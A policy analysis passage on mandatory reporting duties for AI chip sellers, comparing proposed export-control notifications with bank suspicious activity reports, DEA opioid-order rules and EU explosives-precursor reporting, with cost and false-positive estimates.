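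The EU has a better arrangement for warning other sellers than BIS's private letters, which go only to individual suppliers. When one member state imposes a licence requirement under Article 4, it shares relevant information about the goods and the end user with the others, unless it thinks the case is too sensitive. If a buyer fails in Rotterdam and then tries Hamburg, the authorities there may already know about him.

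### When local law gets in the way

A foreign reseller may worry that reporting a customer to BIS would break the law at home. Data-protection law is the easiest part of this problem to manage, because it protects people, and a transaction notification mostly describes companies and machines. Singapore's data-protection act largely exempts business contact details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has no such exemption, and under its Article 48 a foreign authority's demand alone doesn't justify sending personal data abroad. A European reseller could avoid most of this problem by giving BIS the company's general telephone number and a shared email address.

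Reports on beneficial owners would be harder because they name individuals. Secrecy rules also restrict the sharing of some of the best evidence. A bank in Singapore may see money for a server order arrive from Shenzhen, but Singapore's Banking Act limits what the bank can disclose about a customer. The bank can report a suspicion to Singapore's financial-intelligence office much more easily than to BIS.

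The most serious conflict is with China's laws. Its Data Security Law forbids companies in China to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law bars organisations from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets the injured company sue. In May 2025 the commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped to enforce US restrictions on Huawei's AI chips might be breaking the latter law.

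A Malaysian distributor with an office in Shenzhen, for example, could be sued in China if it reports a Chinese-owned customer to BIS and the customer loses its supply. If it doesn't report the customer, it could lose its own supply from Nvidia. A small reseller without Chinese operations can mostly ignore the risk of a lawsuit, so the duty would be hardest on established regional companies, which are otherwise the most likely to comply.

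A local reporting duty would ease this conflict. If Malaysian law required the distributor to notify the Malaysian government, the distributor would be obeying the law of the country where it operates, and Malaysia would decide what to tell BIS. China could still object, but its complaint would be with the Malaysian government. BIS would receive the information later, and Malaysia might withhold some of it.

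### Could two governments match their reports?

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of the importing companies and data-centre operators so that Malaysia could enter them in a registry and monitor whether the equipment later left the country (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026)).

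His answer undermines an assumption in the Merbok example, that Malaysian customs could tell how many AI servers a company had imported. Customs presumably has a declaration for each lawful shipment, but the international tariff codes don't distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones.

BIS may not have a complete list either. It has no declaration for a server that was shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, and until November 2026 many such sales needed no licence. BIS should learn about new lawful shipments from licence applications and from reports on American-owned buyers. For machines already in Malaysia, it would have to ask Nvidia and the server makers, who may know only the first distributor.

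Suppose the US and Malaysian governments each had a good record of the same consignment. The seller's report to BIS lists 400 serial numbers, Merbok's name and a hall in Johor, while the Malaysian declaration lists a forwarder's name and 50 pallets of "computers". The records share no field. If both included the number of the air waybill, the carrier's receipt for the goods, a computer could match them at once. BIS already asks for that number in its old report on high-performance computers. Without the number, an analyst would have to compare dates, weights and values, which is difficult when a forwarder splits a shipment.

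Company names are poor identifiers. BIS's Entity List places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but Indonesian company names usually begin with "PT", and the company that Indonesian officials raided was called PT Megaspeed International Indonesia. These could be one company or two. Billing addresses can mislead even more. Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 to customers billed in Singapore, but shipped less than 2% there. Its sales billed to Singapore would therefore far exceed Singapore's imports of its products, mostly for innocent reasons.

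The US government also has reasons to hesitate. Export declarations are confidential under US law, and Commerce would probably have to find that sharing them served the national interest. A list of who owns AI servers would be useful to thieves and competitors, and The News International describes Malaysia's planned registry as public, which would increase the risk of misuse. BIS could instead answer individual questions. A Malaysian officer who found a server at a port could send BIS its serial number and learn who was supposed to have it.

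Senator Cotton had asked for closer cooperation a year earlier in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Cotton, 2025). He suggested sharing information with Malaysia and helping it screen the owners of new data-centre companies for Chinese involvement. He also proposed faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion features, which would give importers a reason to identify their shipments accurately.

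The two governments could start with the three companies that BIS lists as located in Malaysia, since both already know the companies' names. Exchanging import records and serial numbers would show whether the governments' files can be matched.

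## How have similar reporting duties worked in other trades?

Malaysia's notice requirement for AI chips produced little public evidence in its first 16 months, so trades with older reporting duties are the best guide to how such duties work. US banks report suspicious transactions, and US drug distributors report suspicious orders for opioids. In the European Union, sellers report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors, which are ordinary chemicals, such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide, that people can use to make bombs.

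| | US banks | US drug distributors | EU sellers of explosives precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspicious transaction of at least $5,000, completed or attempted | Order of unusual size, frequency or pattern, or one that looks suspicious for another reason | Suspicious purchase, completed or attempted |
| Deadline | 30 days after detection, or 60 if there is no suspect yet | On discovery | 24 hours after the seller considers it suspicious |
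| Legal protection for the reporter | Immunity from claims over the report | None in the rule | None in the regulation |
| Ban on telling the customer | Yes | None in the rule | None in the regulation |
| Routine reports as well? | Yes, on cash transactions above $10,000 | Yes, on opioid shipments | No |

### Secret reports from banks

A bank has to report a suspicious transaction even if it refuses to carry it out, because the rule in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* covers anything "conducted or attempted" at the bank. If a customer tries to wire $200,000 to a company with no visible business and can't explain why, the bank can refuse the transfer but still has to report it. The suppliers in the Georgia case had no such duty when they refused the server order.

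A bank must report a transaction that is out of character for the customer if, after looking at the available facts, it knows of no reasonable explanation. It doesn't need to believe that a crime has taken place.

The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. If a crime is under way, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. Otherwise it has at least 30 days to file, which would be slow for chips. In the Super Micro case, at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks. A compliance officer who became suspicious on the first day could have reported it after the last of those servers had left and still met the banks' deadline.

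With narrow exceptions, a bank may not tell anyone outside government that it has filed a suspicious activity report. If somebody subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. The ban keeps suspects from moving money or destroying records. A chip seller would find it harder to keep a report secret, because a buyer whose order the seller has just cancelled can guess why.

Secrecy also hides the results. The Houston smugglers' bank may have reported the wire transfers from China, but telling a journalist that it had would be illegal. The public record therefore can't show whether bank reports helped solve the smuggling cases. Secrecy shields officials from some scrutiny too. According to a letter that Senator Wyden's office published in August 2026, FinCEN and the FBI have apparently directed banks to help with dragnet searches of customers who had done nothing suspicious. The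 letter includes a request for GAO to investigate.

Congress has shielded banks from liability to customers for filing a report about them or for not telling them about it. The law firm Gunster cautions that this immunity is not absolute. A server maker would want similar protection before telling BIS that a customer might be a smuggler, but an American statute would not protect a distributor from being sued in China.

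The shield also does not stop investigators from looking at the bank itself. Arnold & Porter (2023), another law firm, advises banks that a grand jury subpoena may follow a report about export evasion. A chip distributor with doubtful sales in its own files would have to weigh that risk before reporting a customer.

### How many of the reports do investigators use?

Financial institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2025 total is about 13,000 a day.

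Investigators use the reports that banks file. The US tax agency's criminal investigators searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases in 2025, and about one in ten of their new investigations began with a suspicious activity report. In a survey for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding existing cases.

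FinCEN also reports that 88.6% of new IRS criminal cases had at least one filing associated with the main subject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure includes routine reports on cash, and the database holds so many filings that a suspect may well appear in one that played no part in the case.

Nobody knows what share of the 4.8 million reports are useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies mostly don't record whether a report contributed to an arrest or conviction. Congress told the Justice Department to collect these statistics, but the department got none from the agencies it asked. As a result, FinCEN can't give banks full feedback on which reports helped. The existing rules for banks' programmes had no standard for effectiveness. In April 2026, 56 years after the Bank Secrecy Act became law, FinCEN (2026) proposed to refocus the programmes on providing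 highly useful information instead of on technical compliance.

BIS could avoid this problem because it would be building its reporting system from scratch. If it recorded from the first day which reports led to an inspection, a seizure or a listing, it would know within a year or two whether the duty was working. Adding such records after several million reports would be very hard.

### Routine reports on cash

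Banks file a currency transaction report, their equivalent of a transaction notification, whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted about 167 million of these reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement opened only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, though some agencies also keep copies in their own systems.

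An estimated 96% of law enforcement agencies with direct access used the cash reports, and 91% considered them important. Investigators use the reports as a database, searching for a suspect's name, date of birth or account number, and the other reports stay unread until somebody needs them. Investigators seldom open a case from cash reports alone. IRS investigators opened an average of about 35 cases a year from them between 2020 and 2022.

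Investigators would probably use chip notifications in a similar way, searching them after a server turns up in the wrong place but rarely opening an investigation because of one. Low readership would therefore be a poor reason to abolish the reports. A better reason is GAO's survey estimate that 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports. Chip investigators would have no such substitute, since sellers file neither kind of report on most sales.

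GAO also found problems that a chip rule could repeat. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. A threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports. A fixed TPP threshold would similarly cover smaller and smaller sales, because it would take fewer chips to reach it as chips get faster. A threshold based on the number of items, like the 100 in draft § 743.7, would instead exempt more and more computing power. Both kinds of threshold would need regular revision.

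Banks also struggled with the rule on adding up transactions. Some began to collect details at $500 in case a customer came back later the same day, while others waited until a transaction passed $10,000. One bank prepared reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators said such reports could be hard to follow. The draft chip rule also leaves it unclear how sellers should add up transactions.

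### Asking every bank at once

FinCEN has two tools that chip sellers lack. One, known as section 314(a), lets an investigator have FinCEN ask thousands of financial institutions whether they have dealt with a named suspect. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each name.

BIS could easily use this method for chips. After the anonymous tip in the Georgia case, it could have sent the names of the buyer and his associates to every large server maker and asked who else had heard from them. It would have had to ask far fewer firms than the 13,887 institutions on FinCEN's list. Asking would also alert the firms to BIS's interest in the buyer, so BIS would have to be careful about whom it asked.

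The other tool, section 314(b), lets banks share suspicions with each other. More than 7,200 institutions have registered for it, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, a little over 1%, mentioned it. This suggests that permission alone doesn't lead to much sharing.

### When banks report export evasion

BIS and FinCEN have tried to find leads on export violations in bank reports. In June 2022 they asked banks to add a key term, FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS, to any report about suspected evasion of the export controls on Russia. An analyst could then search for the term instead of reading several million reports.

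FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* found 333 reports with the key term in a little over a year, describing almost $1 billion of suspicious activity. The dollar total overstates the activity because it includes payments that never went through and updates to earlier reports. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, so the key term picked out roughly one in 14,000, few enough that even a small agency can read them all.

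One case concerned an American maker of parts for fluid transfer systems. It received payments from Russia until October 2022, when a company in Central Asia began to pay it instead. The bank could see the change in its records, and so could the manufacturer, but the manufacturer had no duty to tell anyone.

FinCEN states that the reports led BIS to open new investigations, detain and seize shipments, and add companies to the Entity List. It gives no numbers for these outcomes, so the reports' success is plausible but hard to measure. In most cases the payment details didn't specify the exact item, which was a serious limitation. Banks usually worked out the customer's industry from its account file or public sources.

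In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) and FinCEN introduced a second term, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, for evasion unconnected with Russia. BIS named advanced semiconductors among its priorities. FinCEN's published analysis ends four months before that, so it contains no evidence about chips going to China. BIS has continued to press banks since then. After it issued its AI chip guidance in May 2025, a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official* said BIS was starting to treat the financial sector as its "eyes and ears".

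A bank's report and a seller's report would complement each other. In the Houston case, the seller knew what was in the boxes and the bank could see where the money came from. If both had reported and used the same company name or registration number, BIS could have matched the two reports. Chip sellers' reports should also include the same key term that banks use, since adding one takes almost no effort.

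### The pharmacy that ordered too much

Drug distributors are the closest match to chip distributors. Both stand between the maker and the final seller, and both have some customers who lie about where the goods are going. Drug distributors must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to sell opioids. The DEA requires them to run a system that identifies suspicious orders, and to report those orders. They must then either refuse the order or investigate it, and they can ship it only if they find that diversion is unlikely.

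The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), which involved a drug wholesaler in Ohio. In 2008 the DEA accused Masters of failing to report suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. Masters paid $500,000 to settle and built a computer program to catch such orders. For each drug, the program used a pharmacy's highest monthly total from the previous six months as a limit, and it held any order that took the pharmacy past that limit in any 30-day period. It also held orders that came too often or at odd times.

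The program held orders, but staff often didn't follow up as required. They were supposed to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation, check it and get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month. On hundreds of occasions they neither did this nor reported the order. They deleted some held orders, and reduced others to a normal-looking size before filling them. Reducing an order may have kept some pills off the illegal market, but DEA never learned that the pharmacy had asked for more. BIS missed the same kind of information when suppliers cancelled the Georgia order.

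When Masters' staff did ask pharmacies about their orders, they accepted weak answers. One pharmacy said it ordered so much oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes, and Masters didn't record the homes' names. In other cases the staff noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but still didn't tell DEA.

DEA revoked Masters' registration in September 2015, and the court upheld the decision in June 2017, almost nine years after the first accusation.

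### "Suspicious" or "likely"?

Much of the case depended on what made an order "suspicious". The administrative law judge who first heard it thought that Masters had to report an order only if its staff found that the pharmacy was "likely" diverting drugs. By that standard, she found one failure to report. The head of DEA ruled that suspicion requires far less evidence than that, and found hundreds of failures. The court agreed with DEA that an order on hold was suspicious unless the staff had dispelled the suspicion.

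The EAR's high-probability test for "knowledge" is close to the judge's "likely", so a chip-reporting duty that used it could let a seller do what Masters did and owe almost no reports. A seller could make a similar argument from the phrase "credible information" in the Senate's Chip Security Act.

The court also said that a distributor that reports a suspicious order and declines to fill it doesn't have to investigate. It has to dispel the suspicion only if it wants to ship the order. This rule would suit chip sellers well, because a small reseller with no investigators could comply by refusing the sale and reporting it by email.

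### Why did distributors report so little?

Money is part of the explanation. A distributor could make a sale by releasing an order without reporting it. If it reported the order, it had to refuse it or spend time investigating it. The penalties were also modest at first. Pike and Weinstein, of the consultancy Analysis Group, list settlements of $44 million with Cardinal Health and $150 million with McKesson, which each had revenue of more than $100 billion a year.

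The companies blamed the rule, with some justification. Analysis Group's *Making the Right Call* says that in nearly 50 years DEA gave little guidance on what "suspicious" meant beyond the few words in its regulation. According to Hull (2018), in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, the industry was still complaining about the lack of clarification after the Masters ruling. But vagueness doesn't explain why Masters' staff edited orders that their own program had stopped, since they knew which orders looked wrong.

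In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle thousands of opioid lawsuits by states and local governments, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed that sales staff would have no influence over decisions about suspicious orders, and that an independent clearinghouse would combine the three companies' data on where opioids were going.

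Both terms would make sense for chips. The first might have helped the compliance staff at Super Micro, where senior managers allegedly worked to lift holds the staff had placed. The second would expose a buyer like the invented Merbok.

### DEA already had the shipping data

Throughout these years, manufacturers and distributors were also reporting their opioid shipments to DEA's ARCOS database, whether or not an order looked suspicious. DEA therefore had roughly what Grunewald and Fist want for BIS, and it still failed to stop the diversion. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received almost 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years. DEA could have seen that something was wrong without a tip by ranking pharmacies by pills per resident.

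The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* found that some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so DEA often waited a full year for all the ordering information it needed. The draft chip rule allows up to 60 days, which is better, but an analyst who wants to compare a buyer's purchases from several sellers must still wait for the slowest seller to report.

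DEA also shared little of what it knew with distributors. Each distributor could see its own sales to a pharmacy but not its competitors'. In February 2018, DEA began showing distributors how many others had sold the same drug to a customer in the previous six months. This count reveals no prices or names, and a similar count would have been useful to Megaspeed's remaining suppliers.

The opioid record is the best evidence available on combining routine data with suspicious-order reports, and it is discouraging. It shows that a government can require both for decades and get little from either. But for years the companies withheld many of the reports and DEA made poor use of the data, so the record doesn't prove that the combination can't work.

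### Twenty-four hours for explosives chemicals

The EU's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, has the shortest reporting deadline. One of its aims is the reporting of suspicious transactions "throughout the supply chain", according to the European Commission report in EU Monitor's *Delegated acts of the Commission under Regulation 2019/1148* (2023). Wholesalers, shops and online marketplaces must all report them. The warning signs are mostly customer behaviour, such as being unable to explain what the chemical is for, wanting an unusual amount, refusing to show identification or insisting on paying in cash.

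Sellers must also report large thefts and disappearances within 24 hours of detecting them. The regulation thus requires both suspicious-order reports and diversion reports, while none of the American proposals for chips requires both. A business that sells these chemicals to another business must also tell the buyer about the reporting duty. A chip rule could copy this clause to reach later resellers.

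The 24-hour deadline for reporting a suspicious purchase runs from when the seller considers it suspicious, so a seller can delay the deadline by not deciding whether it is. For chips, it would be safer to start the 24 hours at an event that leaves a record, such as a hold on an order. In the Georgia case, the server maker put the order on hold in February 2024, and a report a day later would have reached BIS about two months before the second attempt. A chip seller could meet that deadline more easily than a shop assistant, because a server order usually takes weeks to negotiate.

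There is much less evidence on whether the EU duty works. The regulation's *Article 21 Evaluation* gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to assess the regulation and report its findings. In 2017 the Commission found that authorities in some member states were receiving more reports under the previous law. But the increase could have come from greater vigilance or from more suspicious purchases, and it doesn't show how many attacks the reports prevented. The regulation is therefore more useful to chip regulators as a drafting model than as evidence that a short reporting deadline helps catch offenders.

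### Where AI chips differ

Some of the difficulties in these trades should be milder for chips. There are far fewer buyers of AI servers than bank customers. The servers also have serial numbers, so BIS could send someone to a data centre to look for a particular machine. DEA has to look for suspicious totals because nobody can tell which distributor sold a pill once it has left its bottle.

Detecting an unusual order will be harder, however. Masters' program compared each pharmacy's orders with its own past orders, but a smuggler's front company may place one enormous order and have no order history. The method can also miss regular customers, since a pharmacy that diverts drugs from the start will have a high limit. Honest AI companies also grow quickly, so a cloud provider that doubles its order may just have signed a large client. A chip seller would do better to compare the order with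 the buyer's business and its data centre's power supply.

DEA was moving towards that kind of test. It found it suspicious that a pharmacy paid Masters $39 for oxycodone when insurers would reimburse only $32, because an honest pharmacy would lose money on those sales. The court accepted that size, frequency and pattern were only examples of what can make an order suspicious. Chip sellers could ask similar questions about a customer that pays far more than the market price for servers it says it will rent out cheaply.

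The hardest difference to overcome is that many chip sellers are abroad. DEA could put Masters out of the opioid business by revoking its registration, and federal agencies regularly examine banks for compliance. BIS does not register chip distributors or routinely inspect them. It could gain power closer to DEA's by requiring distributors in any country to register before receiving advanced AI chips, and to file reports to stay registered. A distributor in Penang that stopped filing would then lose its legal supply of those chips.

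## What would compliance cost, and who would bear it?

An hour of reporting paperwork per server would cost a distributor very little compared with the server's price, which was about $266,000 in the Georgia case. The larger costs would come from delaying shipments and deciding which customers look suspicious.

### BIS's estimates

US agencies have to estimate how much time their forms take. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 more submissions of other kinds, such as foundries' reports and requests to join the approved lists. It estimated that these other submissions would take 385 more hours a year across the industry, or less than 14 minutes each. At $100 per hour of staff time, they would cost $38,500 a year, roughly the price of one H100.

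The 14-minute estimate for the foundry's report is probably too low. The report includes the 21-question vetting form, and by law the estimate should include the time spent looking up the answers. Fourteen minutes is not long to find out whether a designer shares its address with a military facility. BIS's standard estimates for an export declaration (3 minutes) and for keeping a record (less than a minute) are lower still. For a licence application, BIS allowed 29.4 minutes in January 2025 and 29.7 minutes by November 2026.

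BIS did not estimate the cost to small firms. Agencies normally have to analyse how a new rule will affect small businesses, but not when the law lets them skip advance public notice, as it does for export controls.

### A large distributor and a small reseller

Suppose a rule requires sellers to report the buyer, the site and each server's serial number for every consignment sold abroad. In this invented example, a large distributor connects its order system to BIS and spends an hour correcting each report that needs it, about one in ten. A small reseller types every report by hand and spends three hours on each, collecting the serial numbers and getting the site operator's details from the customer.

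| Yearly figures | Large distributor | Small reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sold | 10,000 | 150 |
| Consignments | 500 | 30 |
| Software ($250,000, spread over five years) | $50,000 | None |
| Software upkeep | $50,000 | None |
| Staff time on reports, at $100 an hour | $5,000 (50 hours) | $9,000 (90 hours) |
| Training and legal advice | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| **Total** | **$125,000** | **$23,000** |
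| Cost per server | $12.50 | $153 |
| Share of sales at $266,000 a server | 0.005% | 0.06% |

Grunewald and Fist consider the cost of their proposal minor, and on these assumptions they are right. The reseller pays about 12 times as much per server as the distributor, but even if its true cost were five times higher, that cost would be 0.3% of the server's price. If each report took 14 minutes, which is BIS's average, instead of three hours, the reseller would finish a year's reports in one working day.

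The threshold in draft § 743.7 would spare this reseller most of the work. If each server counts as one item, a firm that sells 150 a year will rarely transfer more than 100 in three months, though it would still have to keep count.

These figures leave out the cost of investigating the buyer. BIS already expects sellers of advanced AI chips to identify the final owner, and a reporting rule would make this existing cost harder to avoid. A reseller that now asks few questions would have to ask for the data centre's address, and some customers would refuse to give it.

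Delaying a shipment costs much more than reporting it. If a seller had to wait 30 days before shipping, as Malaysia's directive requires in some cases, interest on a $266,000 server at 8% a year would be about $1,750, or 140 times the large distributor's reporting cost. The buyer could also lose up to $11,520 in rent on the server's eight chips, at the illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour. A notification that lets the seller ship immediately avoids both losses, which is the main reason to prefer notifications for low-risk buyers.

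Sudden rule changes also cost money. Companies had 15 days to comply with most of the January 2025 foundry rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the remote-access rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and it took effect three days later, with a conditional 30-day grace period for some goods already in transit. A seller with servers packed for Malaysia had three days to learn that it needed a licence or had to file a report. A company can automate a stable form cheaply, but if BIS changes the fields every few months, the company has to keep paying programmers to update the system.

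### Which objections are about reporting?

Most of the industry's published objections concern limits on sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made many of them in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere. The rule would also have limited most countries, from India to Luxembourg, to buying 790 million TPP of computing power each, or about 50,000 H100s. The association predicted that companies would apply early and for more chips than they needed, to keep rivals from using up the cap. It also warned that customers would turn to foreign suppliers, citing Huawei's and Alibaba's expansion abroad.

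A notification rule doesn't cap sales or let BIS refuse them, so the association's arguments about lost markets don't carry over directly. Nvidia's similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 was about licensing, and its objection that August to kill switches and hidden access in its chips was about changes to hardware. The association's later opposition to the Chip Security Act was mainly about tracking.

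A weaker version of the lost-sales argument does apply to reporting. Even a buyer with nothing illegal to hide, such as a foreign ministry or a national laboratory, may prefer a supplier that doesn't tell the US government about the purchase. It is hard to say how many would give up Nvidia's chips for that reason. Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips carries its own legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using them could violate the EAR.

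The Semiconductor Industry Association also complained about "transaction monitoring, recordkeeping, and other compliance obligations", and several of its examples should worry anyone drafting a notification rule:

- **Transfers within one company.** One licence exception would have made companies keep records of shipments between their own subsidiaries, which the association thought unnecessary. Draft § 743.7 goes further, because it counts a transfer between affiliates as a change of ownership. A cloud company that reorganised its Asian subsidiaries might have to report thousands of servers that nobody had moved.
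- **Counting the same chip twice.** As dies and wafers passed through factories in several countries, their computing power would have counted against the caps again and again. A registry that added up shipments would make the same mistake, but one that tracked finished servers by serial number would not.
- **Asking for facts the seller lacks.** The foundry rule bars foundries from relying on the specifications of designers that BIS has not approved, so a foundry may be unable to calculate the TPP it is supposed to state. A reseller that has never opened the box could have the same trouble.
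- **One term with two meanings.** "Ultimate consignee" would have meant the buyer's top parent company in one licence exception and something else in the rest of the EAR. A reseller filling in a form with that heading might name the wrong company in good faith.

The association also reported that some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP in two years, which suggests that a fixed TPP threshold would quickly go out of date. At that rate, if BIS set the threshold at the computing power of 100 H200s, it would take about 25 new chips, or three servers, to reach it two years later.

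BIS can fix all of these problems when it drafts the rule. It could exempt transfers within a corporate group if the servers stay where they are, and ask for a model number instead of TPP. The association asked for rules that are "simple and straightforward" to follow and enforce, and a short notification comes closer to that than a licence does.

The association's members, which design and make chips, account for more than 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue. Foreign resellers would pay the most per server and have the least legal help, but they are mostly absent from this debate.

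### What firms already do

Chip firms say they already screen their customers, and the Georgia, Super Micro and Megaspeed cases partly support this claim. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can show a data centre's owner where its chips are, though a smuggler has no reason to install it.

The argument that reporting would be expensive is weaker for firms that already check their buyers. A firm that has checked a buyer, decided against the sale and written an email explaining why has done nearly all the work, and sending that email to BIS takes only a few more minutes. Firms that do very little checking would have to spend more, but only because they have been avoiding a cost that their competitors already pay.

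Voluntary screening also puts careful firms at a disadvantage. After Nvidia cut off Megaspeed, other suppliers reportedly kept selling it Nvidia chips. Nvidia may have lost little, since it was paid when it first sold those chips, but a distributor that turned Megaspeed away would have lost the business to a less careful one. If every seller had to report, BIS could warn the next supplier, and the careful distributor would at least not lose the sale to a rival.

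### Most reports will be about honest buyers

When sellers have to report suspicious orders, they will often suspect honest buyers, a problem that routine notifications avoid. Suppose sellers receive 1,000 orders, 20 of them from smugglers, and their checks catch 80% of the smugglers' orders but also flag 5% of the others. They would report 16 orders from smugglers and 49 from honest buyers, so about a quarter of the 65 reports would involve smugglers.

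That share depends heavily on how common smuggling is, even if the checks stay equally good:

| Bad orders per 1,000 | Smugglers reported | Honest buyers reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 3% |
| 5 | 4 | about 50 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The share is probably higher among new trading companies in Southeast Asia than among established American cloud companies, so the same check will give better reports about the trading companies.

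Reports can be worth reviewing even if few of them identify a smuggler. If an analyst spends two hours on each, 65 reports take 130 hours, or about 8 hours for every smuggler found. If only 2 in 1,000 orders are bad, that rises to about 64 hours per smuggler. Either amount of time is worth spending to stop a $10 million shipment, if BIS has enough analysts.

Sellers can make their reports more accurate by making inquiries first. If a phone call and a request for the data centre's power contract cleared 80% of honest buyers, but also the 10% of smugglers with good forgeries, about 24 reports would remain, 14 of them correct. BIS would get much more accurate reports but miss one or two smugglers, and sellers would pay for 65 inquiries. A small reseller may not be able to afford that, so it should be free to refuse the order and report it without investigating, as drug distributors can.

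### How penalties for silence produce more reports

A seller that cares only about money will report an order when:

chance that the order is bad × chance that BIS discovers the silence × penalty > cost of reporting

Suppose a report costs $5,000, including the time spent dealing with an annoyed customer, and BIS discovers one in ten failures to report. If the penalty is $375,000, the seller saves money on average by reporting any order that is more than about 13% likely to be bad. In the example with 20 smugglers, the flagged orders are 25% likely to be bad, so the seller reports them. Of the 935 orders that passed the check, only 4 (about 0.4%) are bad, so the seller reports none of the 935.

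The legal maximum is higher for large orders. For an order worth $10 million, the seller could owe $20 million, and reporting becomes worthwhile at a 0.25% chance that the order is bad. Even orders that passed the check have a 0.4% chance of being bad, so the seller would now report all 1,000 orders. BIS would hear about all 20 smugglers instead of 16, but it would have to find them among 980 honest buyers, and the reports would be no more useful than a routine spreadsheet of sales because they would no longer show which orders the seller found suspicious.

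Firms don't calculate this precisely, but they respond to enforcement. According to the law firm WilmerHale, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say*, a BIS official told companies in 2025 that the agency planned "more significant penalties" where red flags were present or checks were inadequate. Another law firm, Hughes Hubbard, expected chip suppliers to question foreign cloud companies even about facts that US authorities might only later regard as suspicious. Firms that fear being judged in hindsight like this will report too much.

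BIS could limit over-reporting by reserving heavy penalties for sellers that recorded a suspicion but did not report it, and by being lenient with those that honestly failed to spot a smuggler. A duty to report only refused orders would also help, since few firms would turn down a legitimate $10 million order just to file a report. But it would not cover sellers that noticed a problem and shipped anyway.

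### The legal risk of filing

A seller may also worry that BIS will use the report against it. A server maker that reports a machine in Shenzhen may be admitting that it ignored a red flag when it sold the machine. American companies can't refuse to report by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination, because only individuals have that right.

A reporting duty could cost companies the penalty discount for voluntary self-disclosure. BIS's guidelines define such a disclosure as "self-initiated", and BIS could argue that a report required by law isn't. Losing the discount could double the starting point for the penalty. The rule could prevent this with one sentence treating a prompt diversion report as the first notice of a voluntary disclosure. Otherwise, the company's lawyers will want to finish their own investigation before anyone files, and by then the diverted servers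 will be harder to find.

A customer that loses its supply might also sue, claiming that the report was defamatory or broke a confidentiality agreement. A statute protects banks from such claims, but none of the proposed chip rules would do the same for chip sellers. Making reports mandatory would itself give sellers some protection, because confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires. A firm that sends BIS a voluntary tip has a weaker defence, so honest firms may prefer mandatory reporting.

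Reporting an order is also less risky for the seller than delaying it. If a seller holds an honest customer's $60 million order for a month and the data centre opens late, the customer may have a loss to claim. Sellers can reduce that risk with a contract term that lets them suspend delivery during an export-control inquiry.

### Who could read the reports?

A distributor's customer list is one of its most valuable secrets. Foreign competitors would like to see it, and so would the server makers that supply the distributor, since they could use it to sell to those customers directly. Distributors therefore have good reason to report to BIS rather than up the supply chain, and draft § 743.7 would let them.

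Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from publicly releasing information that companies submit under a reporting requirement, even in response to a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. This protection should cover transaction notifications, suspicious-order reports and diversion reports if BIS makes them compulsory.

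The Act's confidentiality protection has limits. The chairman or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can ask for the information, and the committee can publish it if it decides that secrecy would be against the national interest. BIS can share it with other agencies that enforce the law, including prosecutors who may investigate the seller. The Act also doesn't protect the copy in the seller's own files, which a customer could demand in a lawsuit, and chip sellers, unlike banks, have no rule that lets them refuse.

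A confidentiality law also does not stop hackers. Under the draft, companies would email their spreadsheets to BIS, and together those spreadsheets would show where much of the world's AI hardware is and who owns it. Objecting to that security risk is reasonable, and an encrypted upload page would address it at little cost to BIS.

### Which customers would sellers drop?

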